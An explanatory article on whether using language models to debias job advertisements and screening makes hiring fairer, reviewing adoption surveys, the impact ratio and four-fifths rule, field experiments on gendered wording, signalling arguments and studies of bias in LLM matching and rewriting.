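# Debiasing hiring text with language models, and whether it makes hiring fairer

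## What do employers ask language models to debias, and what would count as fair hiring?

Debiasing hiring text means editing recruitment documents, chiefly job advertisements and résumés, to remove words or details that could disadvantage a group of applicants. Employers have long done some of this by hand or with lists of words to avoid. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it takes almost no effort. A recruiter pastes in a draft and gets back a version without those words. Employers also use these models to read and score applications, sometimes with instructions to ignore sex, race or age.

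Fairer wording may not lead to fairer hiring, although the practice of debiasing hiring text assumes that it does. Discrimination can enter at several points between the advertisement and the signed contract, and an edit at one point may leave the others unchanged.

### From advertisement to offer

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found that 87% of hiring managers use it in at least one stage of recruitment, as CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) reported in July. In a December 2025 survey for its report *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, found that 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting. The two organisations asked different people different questions, so a manager who pastes a draft into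 a chatbot probably counts in the first survey but may well not in the second.

In the Resume Genius survey, 46% of managers use AI to write job descriptions and postings. Catalyst, a non-profit that advises employers on women's advancement, recommends using a language model to find words in a posting that may discourage qualified people from applying.

The next stage is matching, in which software compares vacancies with people's profiles, often before anyone has applied (44% of managers). Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how staffing agencies and job boards recommend jobs by scoring open positions against each candidate. Both authors work for Recruit, a Japanese recruitment company, so they know the industry. At this stage, a model processes the advertisement's wording to decide who should see it.

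Résumé screening is the most common use, cited by 58% of managers. A model may sort or rank the applicants, and it may edit their résumés first. Catalyst suggests removing names to prevent gender or ethnic bias, colleges to prevent elitism, and graduation dates to prevent age bias.

HR Dive reported on a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview directly. Some employers also use AI to analyse candidates' spoken language and tone. Catalyst proposes using the same tools to check interviewers' questions for bias before the interview and their notes afterwards.

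HR staff seem most reluctant to use AI for job offers. One respondent to SHRM's survey named final candidate evaluations and salary negotiations among the tasks to keep away from AI. But in the survey that HR Dive reported, 35% of the companies using AI reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage of the process, and another 39% do so only in the early stages.

Only 20% of the managers in the Resume Genius survey use AI to reduce bias, and SHRM found that 2% of organisations or fewer use it in inclusion and diversity work. Among SHRM's respondents, 56% do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed. So a good deal of debiasing is probably done as one more request in a prompt written mainly to save time.

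### How a rewriter works

A rewriter replaces or removes flagged terms, which are words or phrases that a list or a model marks as biased. In the simpler design, a program compares each word of the advertisement with a fixed list. The usual lists go back to a 2011 study by the psychologists Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay. They separate agentic wording (the language of competition and dominance, which people stereotype as masculine) from communal wording (the language of cooperation and support, which people stereotype as feminine). Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend measuring how much of an advertisement's vocabulary falls on each list and flagging any advertisement in which one kind of wording dominates.

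Matching words against a list ignores context. One of Kitahara and Yamaguchi's sample postings includes the phrase "a dominant firm in our sector", where the flagged word, "dominant", describes the company, not the candidate. Matching also flags "competitive" in both "competitive salary" and "competitive personality".

The newer design uses a language model to find gendered wording. Catalyst tried this on a job description for a mechanical engineer, asking two models to "identify any issues with gendered or stereotypical language and suggest alternatives". A model can usually distinguish competitive pay from a competitive colleague. But there is no word list to inspect, and two models may edit the same draft differently. The two methods can also be combined. Kitahara and Yamaguchi needed deliberately agentic postings, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash draft them from seeded keywords and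 then checked each draft by hand against the 2011 lists. A careful employer could use the same procedure to avoid agentic wording.

Take an invented sentence from an advertisement for a sales job:

> We need a dominant, competitive closer with five years in software sales; base pay is $70,000, and we shortlist on last year's sales figures.

A rewriter might return:

> We need a motivated, collaborative salesperson with five years in software sales; base pay is $70,000, and we shortlist on last year's sales figures.

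Three words have changed, but the job still requires five years in software sales and pays $70,000, and the employer still shortlists on last year's sales figures. A woman who spent half of last year on maternity leave has the same low figures under either version. The new wording may also be less accurate than the old, since "collaborative" misdescribes the job if the sales team competes for commission.

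Beyond wording changes, Catalyst suggests using AI to check whether a posting's requirements match the skills the job needs, and gives the example of a lifting requirement for a remote job. Deleting that requirement changes who qualifies, which swapping adjectives cannot do. A language model may make both kinds of edit when asked to debias a posting, but they should be considered separately.

### Fair wording and fair outcomes

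Language-level fairness means that a text, or a model's output, scores as neutral on a measure of its wording. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) is an early attempt to achieve it. The paper used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to write job advertisements, and built a composite score of their gender bias. Such a score doesn't measure who saw the advertisement, who applied or who got the job.

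Outcome-level fairness means that employers and their software match, shortlist or hire comparable people from different groups at comparable rates. Outcomes can be unfair even when the text is neutral. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who found that Facebook advertisements for careers in science and technology reached men disproportionately even though the wording was gender-neutral.

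To measure outcomes, one starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. The impact ratio then compares groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 10% of men and 7% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 0.7. US federal agencies adopted guidelines in 1978 that include the four-fifths rule, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024).

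Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. In intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, the employer treats someone worse because of sex, race or another protected trait. Throwing out women's applications is intentional discrimination, while requiring every applicant to be six feet tall excludes most women even if the employer didn't mean to. Under the guidelines, adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer can justify the procedure, normally by showing that it is a valid measure for the job. The guidelines' standing is now in dispute because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called their reading of the law unconstitutional, but this doesn't change how adverse impact is calculated.

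The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and when numbers are small, a few hires can change the result. Prevue HR's *Adverse Impact and the Four-Fifths Rule*, a guide from a seller of hiring assessments, describes an employer that hires 4 of 51 women and 6 of 84 men. Women have the higher rate, and the ratio for men is 0.91. If the employer had hired two women instead of four, the ratio for women would have been 0.55, which is below four-fifths. The guidelines therefore say that a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it is based on few people and isn't statistically significant, and that a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

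Whether a hiring process meets the four-fifths threshold also depends on which stages are measured. Suppose women pass both the résumé screen and the interview at 0.85 of the men's rate. Each stage meets the threshold, but the whole process does not, because the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Under the guidelines, agencies first check the "bottom line" of the whole process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the separate steps. A screening tool that rejects too many women could then go unnoticed because interviewers made up the difference later.

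Language models require a further step, because a model that scores candidates from 1 to 10 has not yet selected anyone. Kitahara and Yamaguchi pick the threshold at which the employer would act, calculate the share of each group that reaches it, and divide one share by the other. The choice of threshold can change the result. If four men score 6, 7, 8 and 8 and four women score 6, 7, 7 and 8, a threshold of 7 passes three of each and the ratio is 1. Raising the threshold to 8 passes two men and one woman, and the ratio falls to 0.5.

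### More women selected, the same ratio

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs at a company, 400 of them women. The company selects 7% of the women and 10% of the men. It then rewrites its advertisement, and 500 of the next 2,000 applicants are women. The screening does not change.

| | Old advertisement | Rewritten advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Women applying | 400 | 500 |
| Men applying | 1,600 | 1,500 |
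| Women selected (7%) | 28 | 35 |
| Men selected (10%) | 160 | 150 |
| Women's share of those selected | 14.9% | 18.9% |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The company can truthfully report that it selected 25% more women, but each woman who applied still had 70% of a man's chance of being selected. At the men's rate, 40 women would have been selected in the round before the rewrite and 50 in the round after it. The actual numbers were 28 and 35, so the shortfall grew from 12 women to 15.

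Two separate things produce the number of women selected, and one line of algebra pulls them apart:

women selected ÷ men selected = (women applying ÷ men applying) × impact ratio

Under the old advertisement, that is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, or 28 women to 160 men. Under the new one, it is 0.333 × 0.7 = 0.233, or 35 to 150. The first factor is the make-up of the applicant pool, which an advertisement can plausibly change. The second reflects what happens to people after they apply, and it can stay the same even if a rewriter works perfectly on the first.

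The gain in the first factor is real, and an employer with few women applicants has good reason to want it, but it isn't evidence of whether the screening is fair.

The impact ratio also depends on who applies, so it doesn't measure only how the screening treats applicants. Suppose the 100 additional women are unusually well qualified, and 13 of them get through instead of 7. The company now selects 41 of 500 women, or 8.2%, and the ratio rises to 0.82. That is above the four-fifths threshold, though the screening treats each applicant as it did before. If only 3 of the 100 had got through, the ratio would have dropped to 0.62, again with no change in the screening.

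Under the 1978 guidelines, a larger gap in selection rates may not amount to adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of women or minority candidates atypical, and a smaller gap may amount to it if the employer's actions have discouraged a group from applying. An advertisement that puts off all but the most confident and best-qualified women could make the ratio of selection rates look better, because the women who still apply are more likely to be selected.

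### Holding the applicant constant

The ratio doesn't ensure that the men and women it compares are otherwise similar. The counterfactual résumé test controls for other differences by having the tester submit résumés that differ only in signals of identity, such as the name at the top, and compare the decisions.

Such tests follow the model of a field experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* As Kitahara and Yamaguchi summarise it, résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names, which is an impact ratio of 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Differences in the applicant pool could not explain the gap, because the experimenters wrote the résumés.

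They also varied the quality of the résumés. Higher quality substantially helped résumés with White-sounding names but brought no comparable gain for those with Black-sounding names. Better résumés therefore did not lead to equal treatment, at least from those employers.

Researchers now run the same test, which economists call a correspondence experiment, on language models. This is far cheaper than writing to employers and waiting for replies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes these experiments as a proposed framework for auditing the models. *Who Gets the Callback?* tested several open-source models for gender bias using 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal.

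Kitahara and Yamaguchi take a shortcut by giving their candidates no résumé. They tell the model only that the person is looking for a job and, through an explicit label, the person's gender or race. They warn that such thin profiles probably make the effects look larger than full résumés would. A name is a less explicit signal than a label, but it is harder to interpret because it can suggest class or age as well as race.

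The test can also show only how an employer or a model treats Emily and Lakisha once both have applied. Callback rates and impact ratios leave out a woman who read the advertisement, decided the job was not for her and did not apply. Detecting whether the wording deters women like her requires comparing who applies under the old wording with who applies under the new.

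## Does changing the words of a job advertisement change who applies?

Changing the wording of a job advertisement has little effect, on average, on who applies. In English-language postings, women respond to communal wording so weakly that an employer would struggle to notice. Two teams of economists randomised masculine and gender-neutral nouns in Spanish and German advertisements and found no average effect, though each found a sizeable effect in part of its sample. They argue that neutral wording attracts women when they take it as a sign of what the employer is like. If they are right, language models could weaken the effect by making neutral wording universal.

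### The experiments behind the word lists

*Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) supplied the best-known evidence that agentic wording puts women off. It also supplied the usual lists of agentic and communal words, which come from published inventories of traits that people associate with men or with women. Many entries are stems, so a program counts every word that begins with them. The stem "compet" is meant to match "competitive" but also matches "competent". The communal list includes "respon", which matches "responsibilities", a standard heading in advertisements. A University of Oregon guide describes an online "gender decoder" that works mainly by counting these words.

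The psychologists first checked whether real advertisements for male- and female-dominated fields use different words. In 493 Canadian online postings, agentic words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations such as plumber and 0.70% for female-dominated ones such as nurse. In 3,640 postings aimed at University of Waterloo students, the figures were 1.12% for male-dominated faculties and 0.91% for female-dominated ones. Communal words were about equally common in postings for male- and female-dominated fields. The difference in agentic words is real but small, about one word in a 400-word advertisement.

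They then wrote agentic and communal versions of advertisements for six jobs and showed them to psychology students. The engineering employer was "a dominant engineering firm that boasts many leading clients" in the agentic version and "a community of engineers" in the communal one. A group of 43 students guessed, on average, that women held 43% of the jobs with agentic advertisements and 49% of those with communal ones. In a separate group of 96, women rated the appeal of the agentic jobs 4.16 out of 7 and that of the communal jobs 4.50. Men rated the agentic jobs higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

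In the last experiment, 118 women each read one advertisement for an estate agent. Those who read the agentic version found the job less appealing (3.86 against 4.34) and expected to fit in less well (3.71 against 4.09), but they were no less confident that they could do the work. Gaucher and colleagues concluded that agentic wording deters women by suggesting that they would not belong. In their statistical analysis, the women's lower sense of belonging accounted for part of the drop in appeal.

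Nobody in these experiments applied for a job, and Gaucher and colleagues themselves called for a study of actual behaviour. In their advertisements, 7–8% of the words were gendered, compared with about 1% in real ones. They defend this by arguing that a real job seeker reads dozens of advertisements, so the total exposure is similar. That might explain why a woman gives up on engineering, but it gives a single engineering firm much less reason to edit its own posting, which is only a fiftieth of her exposure if she reads fifty.

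There was also no neutral version. The students compared agentic wording with communal wording, whereas a rewriter that only deletes flagged terms removes agentic wording without adding communal wording.

### English-language postings in the field

Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied job seekers' behavior using two years of data from a recruiting platform, covering about 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers. They scored each posting by how stereotypically feminine its vocabulary was, then looked at who sent the recruiter an inquiry.

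MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports that scoring one standard deviation more feminine was associated with a 0.3% increase in the probability that a woman, compared with a man, would inquire about a posting. If this is a relative change, it means three more women for every thousand who would have inquired anyway. The sample is large enough that even this small difference is statistically significant.

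These data are observational. Castilla and Rho controlled for other features of the postings, but women may prefer jobs with communal wording for reasons other than the wording. That would probably make the effect of wording look larger than it is, so this limitation doesn't strengthen the case for rewriting.

MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior* also describes an experiment with about 2,500 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After a survey, participants could click a link to learn about a part-time job as a research assistant. About 1,500 did, and only they saw the posting, in a randomly chosen agentic, communal or neutral version. The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether women applied.

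This experiment is weaker evidence than its headline number suggests. If half of the 1,500 people were women, about 250 women saw each of the three versions, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points. Women also showed more interest in the job than men under every wording, whereas employers mostly use rewriters for jobs that women avoid. Still, the two studies' findings agree, and together they come closest to testing the kind of edit a language model makes when it replaces "dominant" with "motivated".

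In *Language in job advertisements*, Hu, Denier and colleagues even found an effect in the opposite direction. They analysed 28.6 million UK advertisements from 2018 to 2023 alongside official statistics on who works in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. On their scales of 0 to 100, each extra point for communal personality words lowered women's share of the workforce by an estimated 0.26 percentage points. Each extra point for family-friendly language, such as "parental leave" and "flexible", raised it by 0.31 points. Language about equality and diversity had no detectable effect on the share of racial minorities.

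This result doesn't show that communal wording drives women away, because women's share of a workforce also affects how employers write. To separate the two directions of causation, Hu and colleagues used the length of the advertisement as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that should affect the workforce only through the language being studied. But they used the same instrument for six kinds of language, one at a time, and if length changes all six, it can't affect the workforce through only one of them. The family-friendly result also has a simpler explanation, since an advertisement that mentions parental leave often describes a job that offers it.

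### Masculine and neutral nouns in Spanish and German

Spanish and German job titles have a grammatical gender. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine "ingeniero" for an engineer of either sex, and a neutral rewrite changes it to "ingeniera/o". This is a more visible change than replacing an English adjective.

In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, revised February 2026), Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested gender-neutral wording on Get on Board, a job site for the Latin American technology sector. Between April and November 2020, the site randomised all 2,535 advertisements that employers submitted. Its staff rewrote about half in gender-neutral language and handled the rest as usual. Employers withdrew only two. The economists analysed the 2,201 advertisements they could compare with similar ones posted at about the same time.

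The rewriting raised the share of advertisements with no gendered words in the title, job description or requirements from 43.5% to more than 85%. But the estimated effect on women's share of applicants was a decrease of 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.69 points, so an average increase of much more than 1.2 points is unlikely.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara then asked whether the effect depended on the other advertisements applicants saw. They defined an advertisement's neighbours as those with similar job titles posted within three days of it, because the site would list these together. If the staff had rewritten three of an advertisement's seven neighbours, its share of rewritten neighbours was 43%. This share was random, as was the choice of whether to rewrite the advertisement itself.

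Neutral wording raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6%, in the quarter of advertisements with the fewest rewritten neighbours (on average, about 20% of neighbours were rewritten). The share rose mainly because more women applied rather than because fewer men did. In the other three quarters, the estimates were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

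Those estimates must average about −1.4 points for the overall effect to be near zero. There is no obvious reason why neutral wording would put women off merely because similar advertisements use it too, so this is probably noise, and the 3.7 may contain noise as well. The subgroup that shows the effect also changed between drafts, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023), found the effect in non-remote jobs in certain fields, while the revision reports no clear difference between remote and non-remote jobs.

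Two checks address this concern. Advertisements posted a month or two later should not affect applicants, and the share of these later advertisements that staff had rewritten did not predict the effect. A machine-learning method that searches for the factors an effect varies with also ranked the share of rewritten neighbouring advertisements first. The result deserves some weight, but someone should replicate it.

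Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, made a smaller change on the German job platform Workwise, where Trenkle works. They randomised only the title, so that "Entwickler" (developer) became "Entwickler:in", and left the rest of the advertisement alone. Across 1,898 advertisements, this had no significant effect on the number of women applying. They had planned in advance to estimate the effect separately for three job categories:

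| Job category | Women's share of employment | Change in women's applications per advertisement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 16.3% | −0.1 | 0.88 |
| Business and management | 43.9% | +2.4 | below 0.05 |
| Marketing and sales | 54.0% | −0.9 | 0.41 |

Advertisements in business and management with masculine titles drew 4.9 applications from women on average, so 2.4 more is an increase of about 50%. Women's clicks rose by about 40%. However, the 95% confidence interval for applications, calculated from the published standard error, is wide. It runs from almost no additional applications to 4.7, which would nearly double the number. This was also the only significant result out of three, and the researchers had predicted an increase overall.

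Men's applications did not fall in any category, though many employers expect them to. Gorny and colleagues also surveyed 178 people with hiring experience, who on average predicted that neutral titles would attract women and put men off.

### Changing what the employer asks for

*Words matter* (Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein, 2024) tested the popular idea that women hold back from applying when they don't meet every listed qualification. In an experiment at Uber, 60,000 people viewing advertisements for more than 600 corporate jobs saw either a version that included optional and superfluous qualifications or one that left them out. Leaving them out raised applications by 7%, with similar increases among men and women. An employer that wants more applicants should probably make this edit, but it left women's share of applicants about the same.

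Clarifying a requirement may do more than deleting it. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite an experiment by Katherine Coffman and colleagues, who replaced an ambiguous statement of the required qualifications with a clear instruction about who should apply. Qualified women became 28 percentage points more likely to apply, from a base of 6%. Unlike a synonym for "competitive," the instruction gave them information they needed.

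The largest market-wide effects come from removing explicit requests for men. Del Carpio and Fujiwara summarise the two main studies. Peter Kuhn and Kailing Shen found that after a ban ended such requests on a Chinese job board, women's share of applicants rose by 4.95 percentage points from a base of 5.6%. David Card and colleagues found that after a 2005 reform effectively ended them in Austria, the probability of hiring a woman rose by 5 percentage points from a base of 3%.

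Neither study randomised anything, and a reform or a ban may change employers' behaviour as well as their advertisements. Still, one would expect large effects here, because a woman who reads that an employer wants a man has a good reason not to apply. The word "dominant" gives her at most a hint of that preference.

### Neutral wording as a signal

Economists call a visible choice a signal if people can use it to infer something they can't see. A job seeker can't see how well a company treats women, but she can read its job advertisements. If employers that treat women well are more likely to use neutral wording, she should think better of an employer that uses it.

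Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the share of employers she considers inclusive before reading the advertisement, a the share of inclusive employers that use neutral wording, and b the share of other employers that do. Then:

belief after a neutral advertisement = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose that 60% of inclusive employers and 10% of the others write neutrally worded advertisements. If a job seeker believes that 30% of employers are inclusive, seeing a neutral advertisement raises her estimate of the chance that this employer is inclusive to 72% (0.18 ÷ 0.25). If she starts at 2%, her estimate rises only to 11%, which may not be enough to make her apply. If she starts at 90%, it rises to 98%, but she would probably have applied anyway.

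Gorny and colleagues explain their results by arguing that women expect too little of employers in IT for a job title to change their minds, and already expect enough in marketing, with business and management in between. Neutral titles also drew about 1.9 more applications from women for IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry, where women's expectations may be higher, but not at IT companies. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and the analysis was not registered in advance. There are only three categories, and the theory allows the effect to be largest in any of them, so the fit is only suggestive.

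Better evidence comes from a survey that Del Carpio and Fujiwara ran with Laboratoria, a non-profit that trains Latin American women for technology jobs. Each of 546 graduates saw two fictitious advertisements, one masculine and one neutral, in random order. Neutral wording raised their stated likelihood of applying by 10% and their belief that the company had an inclusive culture by 25%. Much as in the 2011 experiments, the wording changed their opinion of the employer but not whether they thought they met the requirements, which the advertisement stated plainly.

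For most questions, the effect was also larger for the second advertisement, when the women had just seen the other style. This fits the result on Get on Board, where neutral wording had an effect only when most neighbouring advertisements had not been rewritten. But seeing both styles also makes the wording easier to notice, and Del Carpio and Fujiwara acknowledge that the survey can't separate the two explanations.

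Gorny and colleagues tracked the eyes of 136 job seekers in a laboratory to test whether neutral job titles attract clicks merely because they are novel. Women clicked more often on business and management jobs with neutral titles but did not look at those titles significantly longer. This is some evidence against novelty alone, because titles that worked by catching the eye should have increased both clicks and looking time. However, a sample that small could miss a modest difference in looking time.

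A signal also has to be believable. In the survey of people with hiring experience, those who supported gender equality more strongly were more likely to choose a neutral title for an advertisement, even after accounting for whether they expected it to attract applicants. So, at least in Germany, a neutral title does seem to be some evidence that whoever chose it supports gender equality. A sentence about commitment to diversity is just as easy to add, and in the Laboratoria survey it improved women's view of the company's culture but had little other effect.

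People's stated interest is easier to change than their behaviour. In *What Job Would You Apply To?*, researchers at the economic research centre ANIF and the Inter-American Development Bank showed pairs of advertisements to 5,679 people in five Latin American countries and found that inclusive language raised women's stated interest in male-dominated jobs. The Laboratoria survey and the 2011 experiments also measured what people said, and gave positive results. On average, the field studies found almost no effect on people's behaviour.

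### If a model neutralises every advertisement

A language model can change both a and b in the formula. Nearly half of the managers in the Resume Genius survey already use AI to write job descriptions and postings. If their software neutralises wording by default, employers that don't care about inclusion will produce the same text as those that do. The table uses invented numbers, keeping the job seeker's starting belief at 30% and varying how many employers write neutrally.

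| | Inclusive employers writing neutrally | Other employers writing neutrally | Belief after a neutral advertisement | Belief after a gendered one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few use a rewriter | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| Most use a rewriter | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| All use a rewriter | 100% | 100% | 30% | none left to read |

In the last row, the job seeker learns nothing from the wording. An employer that adopts a rewriter early may gain applicants only until its competitors do the same. Most of the research on advertisements consists of experiments with a single company, which can only measure the early gain.

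The middle row also implies that a gendered advertisement looks worse when most others are neutral, so employers might have to rewrite theirs just to avoid standing out. If this were happening on Get on Board, unrewritten advertisements should have attracted fewer women when staff rewrote the ones around them. Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no sign of this. But applicants there rarely saw a list in which nearly every advertisement was neutral, so the study didn't test the conditions in which the penalty should be largest.

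The signalling account is consistent with the large effects of the Austrian and Chinese reforms, even though they removed a kind of wording from the whole market. Only 20% of advertisements in Austria and 12.5% in China had asked for men, so the request distinguished particular employers, and removing it meant women were no longer deterred from applying to them. The masculine noun in Spanish is closer to a default, so job seekers can infer little from it about any one employer. By the same reasoning, a rewriter used by everyone could still affect who applies if it removed rare phrases that job seekers rightly read as warnings. "Dominant" doesn't seem to be one, since the job seekers in Castilla and Rho's data reacted so little to such words.

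If wording affects applicants in some other way, making every advertisement neutral could still help. Masculine nouns may bring men to mind no matter how many advertisements use them. Neutral language everywhere might also persuade more girls to train as engineers, which would take years to show up in applications. Del Carpio and Fujiwara allow for such long-term effects, which their seven-month experiment could not detect. With half the advertisements rewritten, they found an average effect of about zero.

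If the signalling account is right, the additional women applied because neutral wording made employers seem more inclusive. But both field experiments chose at random which advertisements would be neutral, so the employers behind them were no more inclusive than the rest. Employers on Get on Board were also no more likely to choose neutral language for later advertisements after taking part. An employer that runs its posting through a language model and changes nothing else could likewise seem more inclusive without being so.

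### Whether the additional applicants get hired

Most of these studies stop before anyone makes a decision about an applicant. Castilla and Rho's platform data cover inquiries but not applications. Gorny and colleagues observed applications but could not trace their outcomes. They found that neutral titles had no significant effect on the platform's score of how well applicants fitted the job, which suggests that the additional women were not obviously weaker candidates.

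Some employers sorted candidates with a tool on the site, so Del Carpio and Fujiwara could see which candidates the employer had discarded for 1,714 advertisements. Where few neighbouring advertisements had neutral wording, a rewrite raised women's share of the remaining candidates by 4.3 percentage points, close to its effect on women's share of applicants. Only 774 advertisements had a candidate marked as selected, and fewer than a quarter of the full sample had one marked as hired. The estimated effect on hiring is large but very imprecise, and employers that use the tool may differ from those that don't.

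If those figures are right, the additional women passed the first sift at about the same rate as women had before. That would help an employer that wants more women on its shortlist, but a larger share of women is not evidence that the sift was fair.

In the Austrian study, Card and colleagues observed hiring but not applications, so they can't tell how much of the increase came from more women applying and how much from employers choosing differently.

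Gaucher and colleagues also suggested that a rewritten advertisement could attract more women while making some of them less likely to get the job. Communal wording might lead an employer to expect warmth from candidates, and women who come across as assertive already risk being judged not nice enough. None of these studies has tested this possibility.

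## Does rewriting an advertisement change how software matches people to it?

Rewriting an advertisement can change which people software matches to it, but the existing tests don't show that the matches become fairer. A rewriter trained on match results seemed to help women slightly in one dataset and hurt them in another. In six small language models, friendlier wording raised every group's scores but left wider gaps between groups than harsher wording did.

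Matching software often processes an advertisement before any job seeker sees it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this the dominant commercial use of language models in hiring. That is doubtful, because the works they cite date from 2019 and 2020, and the managers in the Resume Genius survey use AI more for screening résumés.

### What a matcher takes from the wording

Many recommenders use embeddings. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the advertisement's list, A, and each candidate's, B:

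similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The recommender ranks candidates by this number. Every word of the advertisement contributes to it, so replacing "dominant" with "motivated" or "Python" with "software" changes the ranking a little.

Some recommenders compare little more than job titles. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) proposes testing them in languages such as Spanish by searching once with the masculine form of a title and once with the feminine, then measuring how closely the two ranked lists of jobs agree. Any disagreement must come from grammatical gender, because nothing else differs between the searches.

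Other systems put the advertisement in a prompt and ask a language model for a judgement. *Who Gets the Callback?* gave each model its Indian advertisements and asked it to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". For Meta's Llama 3.1, the advertisement's wording accounted for about half of the variation in how likely the model was to choose the woman.

A rewriter can't change most of that, because many of the words describe the job. Mentions of typing and remote work were associated with choosing the woman, and mentions of advanced coding, travel and night shifts with choosing the man. Words about power, which are close to agentic wording, mattered much less. An advertisement one standard deviation richer in them had a probability only 0.6 percentage points lower. Llama 3.1 usually followed explicit requests, choosing the man for 87% of the advertisements that asked for a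 man and the woman for 90% of those that asked for a woman. Nobody rewrote the advertisements in this study, so these are correlations, but they suggest that deleting "male candidates only" would have far more effect than softening an adjective. The Austrian and Chinese reforms suggest the same for human applicants.

The same study also shows that small models can be erratic. Reversing the order of the two candidates in the prompt raised the share of advertisements for which Ministral chose the woman from 1.4% to 99.9%, while Llama 3.1's share stayed at 41%.

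### A rewriter trained on matches

A word list can't tell an employer which edits would change a ranking. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, therefore trained a rewriter, AutoRefine, on the recommender's results instead of on wording. The team came from Imperial College London, IBM and the hiring platform Workable. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on existing job descriptions until it can write a plausible one. Fairness plays no part yet.
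2. A stand-in recommender embeds an advertisement and the candidates' profiles using BERT, an older Google model, and picks the 50 most similar candidates.
3. An evaluator compares the mix of sexes and locations among those 50 with a target mix. For the platform data, the target is the mix in the whole pool of candidates. The closer the match, the higher the reward.
4. A second model learns to predict how much reward each possible next token (a word or part of a word) will lead to. It learns from advertisements that the recommender has already scored, because ranking a million candidates after every trial edit would take too long.
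5. When the system rewrites an advertisement, these predictions shift GPT-2's choice of each token.

The shift follows a simple rule, in which V is the predicted reward and β sets how strongly it counts:

new probability ∝ GPT-2's probability × e^(βV)

Suppose GPT-2 gives "competitive" a probability of 0.6 and "collaborative" 0.4, and βV is 0 for "competitive" and 1 for "collaborative". The weights become 0.6 and 1.09, so the probability of "collaborative" rises to 0.64. The system doesn't need a definition of which words are masculine. It will favour "spreadsheet" if that word brings the mix of candidates closer to the target.

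The rule also doesn't measure factual accuracy. Some rewrites changed NVIDIA to MIT, Princeton to Paris, and a biology start-up's "cells and molecules" to "databases and documents". Another changed an internship advertisement to say that the stipend would cover travel for applicants from outside India, when the original said it wouldn't. Korkmaz and colleagues describe such errors as relatively infrequent among 400 test advertisements, though they did not count them systematically. They expect a recruiter to check each draft.

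### Better for women, worse on the score it was trained to raise

The most realistic test used 5,745 job openings and a million candidate profiles from Workable's platform, with a tenth of the openings held back for testing. The stand-in recommender still did the matching, so no one saw or answered a rewritten advertisement.

| Measure | Original | Rewritten | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, women | 0.618 | 0.668 | 0.069 |
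| Impact ratio, men | 0.634 | 0.587 | 0.936 |
| Impact ratio, sex unknown | 0.621 | 0.607 | 0.750 |
| Impact ratio, Asia | 0.438 | 0.462 | 0.212 |
| Impact ratio, North America | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.522 |
| Impact ratio, Oceania | 0.252 | 0.265 | 0.334 |
| Impact ratio, Europe | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.995 |
| Impact ratio, Africa | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.995 |
| Impact ratio, South America | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.990 |
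| Diversity score (closer to zero is better) | −20.96 | −22.67 | 0.961 |

Korkmaz and colleagues present the first row as an improvement for women, significant at the 10% level. But with ten measures, about one would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. The p-values also appear to come from a one-sided test for improvement, because the clearest falls have values near 1. If so, a test for decline would give p-values of roughly 0.01 for Europe, Africa and South America, and those falls would be better supported than the gain for women. The paper reports no impact on location diversity.

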